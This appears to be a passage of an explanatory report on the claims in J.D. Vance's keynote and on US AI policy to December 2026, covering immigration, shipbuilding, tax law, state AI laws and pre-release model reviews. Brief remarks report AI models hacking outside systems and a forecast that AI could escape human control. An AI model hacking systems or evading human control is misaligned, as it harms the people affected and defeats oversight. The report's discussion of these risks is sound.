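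Perhaps the best real-world test is the end of the Bracero program, which at its height brought more than 400,000 Mexicans a year to work on American farms. The US government ended it in 1964, partly in the hope of raising farm wages. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared states that had relied heavily on these workers with states that had not, and found that wages rose no faster where the workers had left. Growers bought machines for crops such as tomatoes and grew less of some crops they could not mechanize. Shmuel San later found a sharp increase in patented inventions for the crops that had depended most on Bracero workers. The two studies support Vance's claim about innovation but count against his claim that it brings higher wages.

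Skilled immigrants seem to have the opposite effect on invention. Jennifer Hunt and Marjolaine Gauthier-Loiselle estimated in 2010 that when immigrant college graduates' share of the US population rises by one percentage point, patents per person rise by 9 to 18 percent. This does not refute Vance, who was talking about cheap labor, but it does mean that a general cut in immigration could reduce innovation. Many people in his audience hire foreign engineers.

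His claim about Canada and the UK is the weakest of the group. British productivity growth was still healthy in the first few years after large numbers of Eastern European workers began arriving in 2004, and it slowed sharply with the 2008 financial crisis. Canada chooses many of its permanent immigrants for their education and skills, though it also admitted many temporary workers and students after the pandemic. Japan has had slow productivity growth with very little immigration. Immigrants make up about as large a share of the population in the United States as in Britain, yet American productivity growth has been faster than Britain's or Canada's.

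Immigration can also lower a country's average productivity without making anyone less productive. If 100 workers each produce $60 worth of goods an hour, and 10 newcomers each produce $30 worth, the average falls to about $57. Cheap labor may well have discouraged investment in some British and Canadian industries, but Vance's only evidence was that both countries had high immigration and weak productivity.

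### Ships and factory jobs

Vance said that one Chinese state-owned firm had built more commercial ships in the previous year than America had built since the Second World War. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published nearly the same comparison that month, but by tonnage rather than number of ships. A large modern container ship carries many times as much as a cargo ship of the 1950s, so a Chinese firm can build more tonnage with far fewer ships. Still, he was right about the main point, since China builds more than half of the world's commercial tonnage and the United States builds almost none.

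Cheap labor does not explain this very well. The next largest shipbuilders are South Korea and Japan, where wages are high. A 1920 law has also protected American shipyards for a century by reserving trade between American ports for ships built in the United States. The yards never became competitive abroad, which is a poor precedent for using tariffs to revive an industry. The government ordered and paid for the Liberty ships during World War II.

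Vance also cited 10,000 new manufacturing jobs in the latest monthly report as part of "a massive reversal", after a loss of more than 100,000 the year before. At that pace, recovering the loss would take more than ten months. The gain was less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 12.8 million U.S. manufacturing jobs. He also said that 9,000 auto jobs were added that month, which leaves only about 1,000 for all other manufacturing. Vance credited tariffs for the auto jobs, but Trump's new tariffs on imported cars did not take effect until April.

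The reversal that Vance saw in one month's figures did not last the year. Manufacturing employment declined slowly during the rest of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and McGillis was still arguing in late 2026 that the tariffs had failed to revive it. New factories take years to build, so the car plants that Vance mentioned may still bring jobs.

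## What did he say about AI risk and regulation, and what did the government do next?

Vance said little about AI risk in the keynote and proposed no rules for AI. Over the next year the administration cut taxes, as he had promised, and fought state AI laws. Its approach changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Officials set up a way to examine the strongest models before release, though participation was officially voluntary. In December 2026 the administration still opposed binding limits on AI development.

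### The passages in the speech

Vance brought up AI's risks, or regulation of any kind, in only a few places:

- He repeated his message from Paris that "we shouldn't be afraid of artificial intelligence", and said Americans should "seek to dominate" new technologies.
- He said the Biden administration had made it harder to innovate.
- He thought people were too afraid that AI would replace jobs, though he granted that innovation sometimes disrupts the labor market.
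- He asked whether China would "pass up on the opportunity to use AI" to undermine its rivals, and thought the answer was obvious.
- He conceded, "Yes, there are concerns. Yes, there are risks," and went straight on to call for "optimism and hope".
- He complained that America had "overregulated our industries" and promised to "slash regulations".

He never used the word "safety" or said which risks he meant. Elsewhere in the speech, he responded to worries about lost jobs and closed factories, not about criminals misusing AI or people losing control of it. The only regulations he identified were environmental ones, which matter to AI mainly because data centers need a lot of electricity.

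In the keynote itself, Vance promised general deregulation. Anyone who took it as a signal against AI safety rules was relying mostly on his Paris speech, where he had said he hadn't come to talk about safety. That reading was fair, because he began the keynote by standing by the Paris speech and left out its main qualification, that safety concerns do not all "go out the window".

Supporters also treated Paris as the turning point. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce two weeks before the keynote, called the Paris remarks "a much-needed paradigm shift". A year later, Kratsios (2026), speaking for the White House at the India AI Impact Summit, recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". In the keynote, Vance held to the same position but added almost nothing on AI risk.

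### Tax cuts and state laws

Vance's tax promises soon became law. In May 2025 the House passed a version of the tax bill that would also have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Several Republicans had opposed it, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, who feared it would block state laws protecting children and artists. Later that day Vance broke a 50–50 tie to pass the rest of the bill, and Trump signed it on July 4.

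The law made most of the 2017 tax cuts for individuals permanent and restored full expensing for equipment and domestic research. It also extended full expensing to new factory buildings, as Vance had told the founders it would, but only if construction begins before 2029. Servers count as equipment, so the law lowered the cost of building data centers as well as factories.

The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Much of it fits the keynote. It directed agencies to look for rules that hold back AI and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI-related funds. It also called for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had begun under Biden.

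But America's AI Action Plan gave more attention to some risks than Vance had. It described how the most advanced AI systems work as "poorly understood" and recommended research on interpreting and controlling them. It also recommended that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it did not require companies to submit models for testing. For workers whose jobs AI displaces, it proposed retraining, which Vance had not offered in March.

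Trump returned to the state laws with an executive order on December 11, 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits, funding and pressure on Congress. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, Jenner & Block gave the deadline for the list as March 11, 2026, and expected Colorado and California to be the main targets.

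Trump also asked his advisers to work with Congress on a federal law that would preempt state rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, many in Congress, including Republicans, had opposed an earlier draft, and the final version explicitly limited what the federal law should override. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the administration sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. They had not become law by June.

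The fight over state laws split the coalition that Vance had tried to hold together. Technology investors wanted a single, light set of federal rules, while populists such as Hawley did not want to give up state protections for little in return.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The news alarmed people in Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Such a model helps whoever uses it first, so a bank or hospital with early access can fix its systems before criminals get a similar one. This gave even officials who disliked regulation a reason to want access before the public.

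Trump planned to sign an order on the subject on May 21, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders. Earlier drafts included a request that companies provide 90 days of early access. The version he signed on June 2 reduced that to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

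The text of the order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a system that works like this:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
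3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model would not meet it just because it was dangerous in some other way or might put millions of people out of work. Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorized mandatory licensing.

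He gave up little with that last concession. Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have required licenses without a new law or an existing power, and the order cited no such power.

CAISI already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks before release, a process the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traced to the Biden administration. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told CPO Magazine that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed up before the order, and that Mythos sped up a "return" to examining models before release. The order added the classified threshold, the period of early access and a government role in choosing who gets a model first. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order the administration's most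 significant step toward federal oversight of AI.

### Is the system really voluntary?

About a week after Trump signed the order, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI in practice. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reported that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and did not want such a process to become the long-term norm.

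Officials finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but were still keeping it secret as of October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only".

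The GPT-5.6 release is good evidence for that charge, since a company changed its plans under government pressure and said it disliked the precedent. But a license is a legal requirement, and nothing in the order would make it illegal for companies to refuse. While the framework is secret, it is hard to judge how freely they can refuse in practice.

Other critics thought the government had gone too far. RANE warned that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing ones. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) attacked the new regulation from a libertarian position. Vance had raised a similar concern in Paris, where he said restrictions would favor established companies. A secret framework could have that effect even without a formal rule, because the largest developers deal with officials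 regularly, while a startup may not know what officials expect.

### Vance's later statements

Two months after the keynote, Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. He also said he had read a paper by an earlier guest of Douthat's, who had forecast that AI could escape human control within a few years. He thought the Catholic Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. Vance sounded much more worried than he had in the keynote, though he repeated its story about cash machines.

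Vance made the same point about China in military terms when he told the radio host Glenn Beck that he did not want Americans to arrive on "the battlefield of the future" with muskets while the Chinese had modern weapons. TheBlaze covered the interview in *'Full pedal to the metal'*.

China's progress is a serious objection to an American pause, because a country that stops alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. It is a much weaker objection to testing, because a 30-day review reduces a company's lead only slightly and may prevent an attack on American networks or the theft of a model. Vance has not said publicly how he would weigh the delay against those security benefits, but the administration evidently accepted some delay in June 2026.

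On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people could lose control of AI and that companies should slow down. He called for an international agreement, industry-wide regulation and independent oversight of model development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, according to the Chinese news article *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026). Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were exaggerating dangers that would never happen.

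Vance answered two days later that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many leading AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". In the same conversation, he said that the administration was concerned about the risks and wanted to "regulate smartly", and that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any rules so that they would last. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) noted that he did not name the companies or explain what they hoped to gain.

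Vance's suspicion of regulatory capture is reasonable, but it does not show that the risks are invented. After the Paris speech, Brundage observed that company leaders and staff had little incentive under this administration to raise the alarm about catastrophic risks, yet kept doing so. He also mentioned an international scientific report on those risks that seemed well protected from industry influence. Other people share Vance's suspicion but support regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wanted the government to regulate AI without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

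In March 2025 Vance talked only about removing regulations. By September 2026 he was willing to discuss adding some, though he hadn't proposed any. He remained cautious for the reasons he had given from the start, which were China and the self-interest of large companies.

### The administration's position in December 2026

Trump was blunter than Vance when he promised on September 29, 2026, that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". He vowed never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to outdo the Industrial Revolution, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

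The same day, he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Musk. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it in court, though it leaves open turning the steps into law later. Vance spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

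Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks saw the accord as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing was enough, because AI models had recently hacked outside systems and would do more damage as they improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation, because the public bears the harm when companies race. Rugaber and colleagues added that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps.

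Scott Kupor, the former Andreessen Horowitz executive who runs the federal personnel office, made the fullest case for the administration's approach in an interview with Curi for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). He argued that AI changes so fast that fixed rules could soon become outdated and have unintended effects. He and other officials thought outside audits and reports to boards would put companies under real legal pressure through securities law, because a company that misleads investors about its risks can face lawsuits and penalties.

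Kupor is right that lawmakers in March 2025 would probably not have foreseen what Mythos could do a year later. But a law doesn't have to specify the technical details. Congress could require testing and let an agency update the threshold, much as the June order leaves the threshold to the National Security Agency. Securities law also protects the public only indirectly, because its purpose is to protect investors. A company could truthfully tell investors about a serious danger and still release the model.

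In early October Trump set up a task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to bring the government's AI work together. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance among its members. According to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had privately encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of it. By then the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

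The administration kept its optimism of March 2025, its emphasis on beating China and its opposition to mandatory rules. But the government now examined the strongest models before their public release. Officials accepted these checks for cybersecurity, where the danger had become concrete, but did little similar for the workers Vance had spoken about.

In November Trump said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and would work with states that wanted to expand it (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). By then his party had lost both houses of Congress. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*) said that many incoming members wanted strict AI rules, but that any bill would have to survive Trump's veto. He hoped this would produce a modest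 law that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation. The task force has 120 days, so its recommendations should reach Trump around the end of January 2027, a few weeks after the new Congress takes office.
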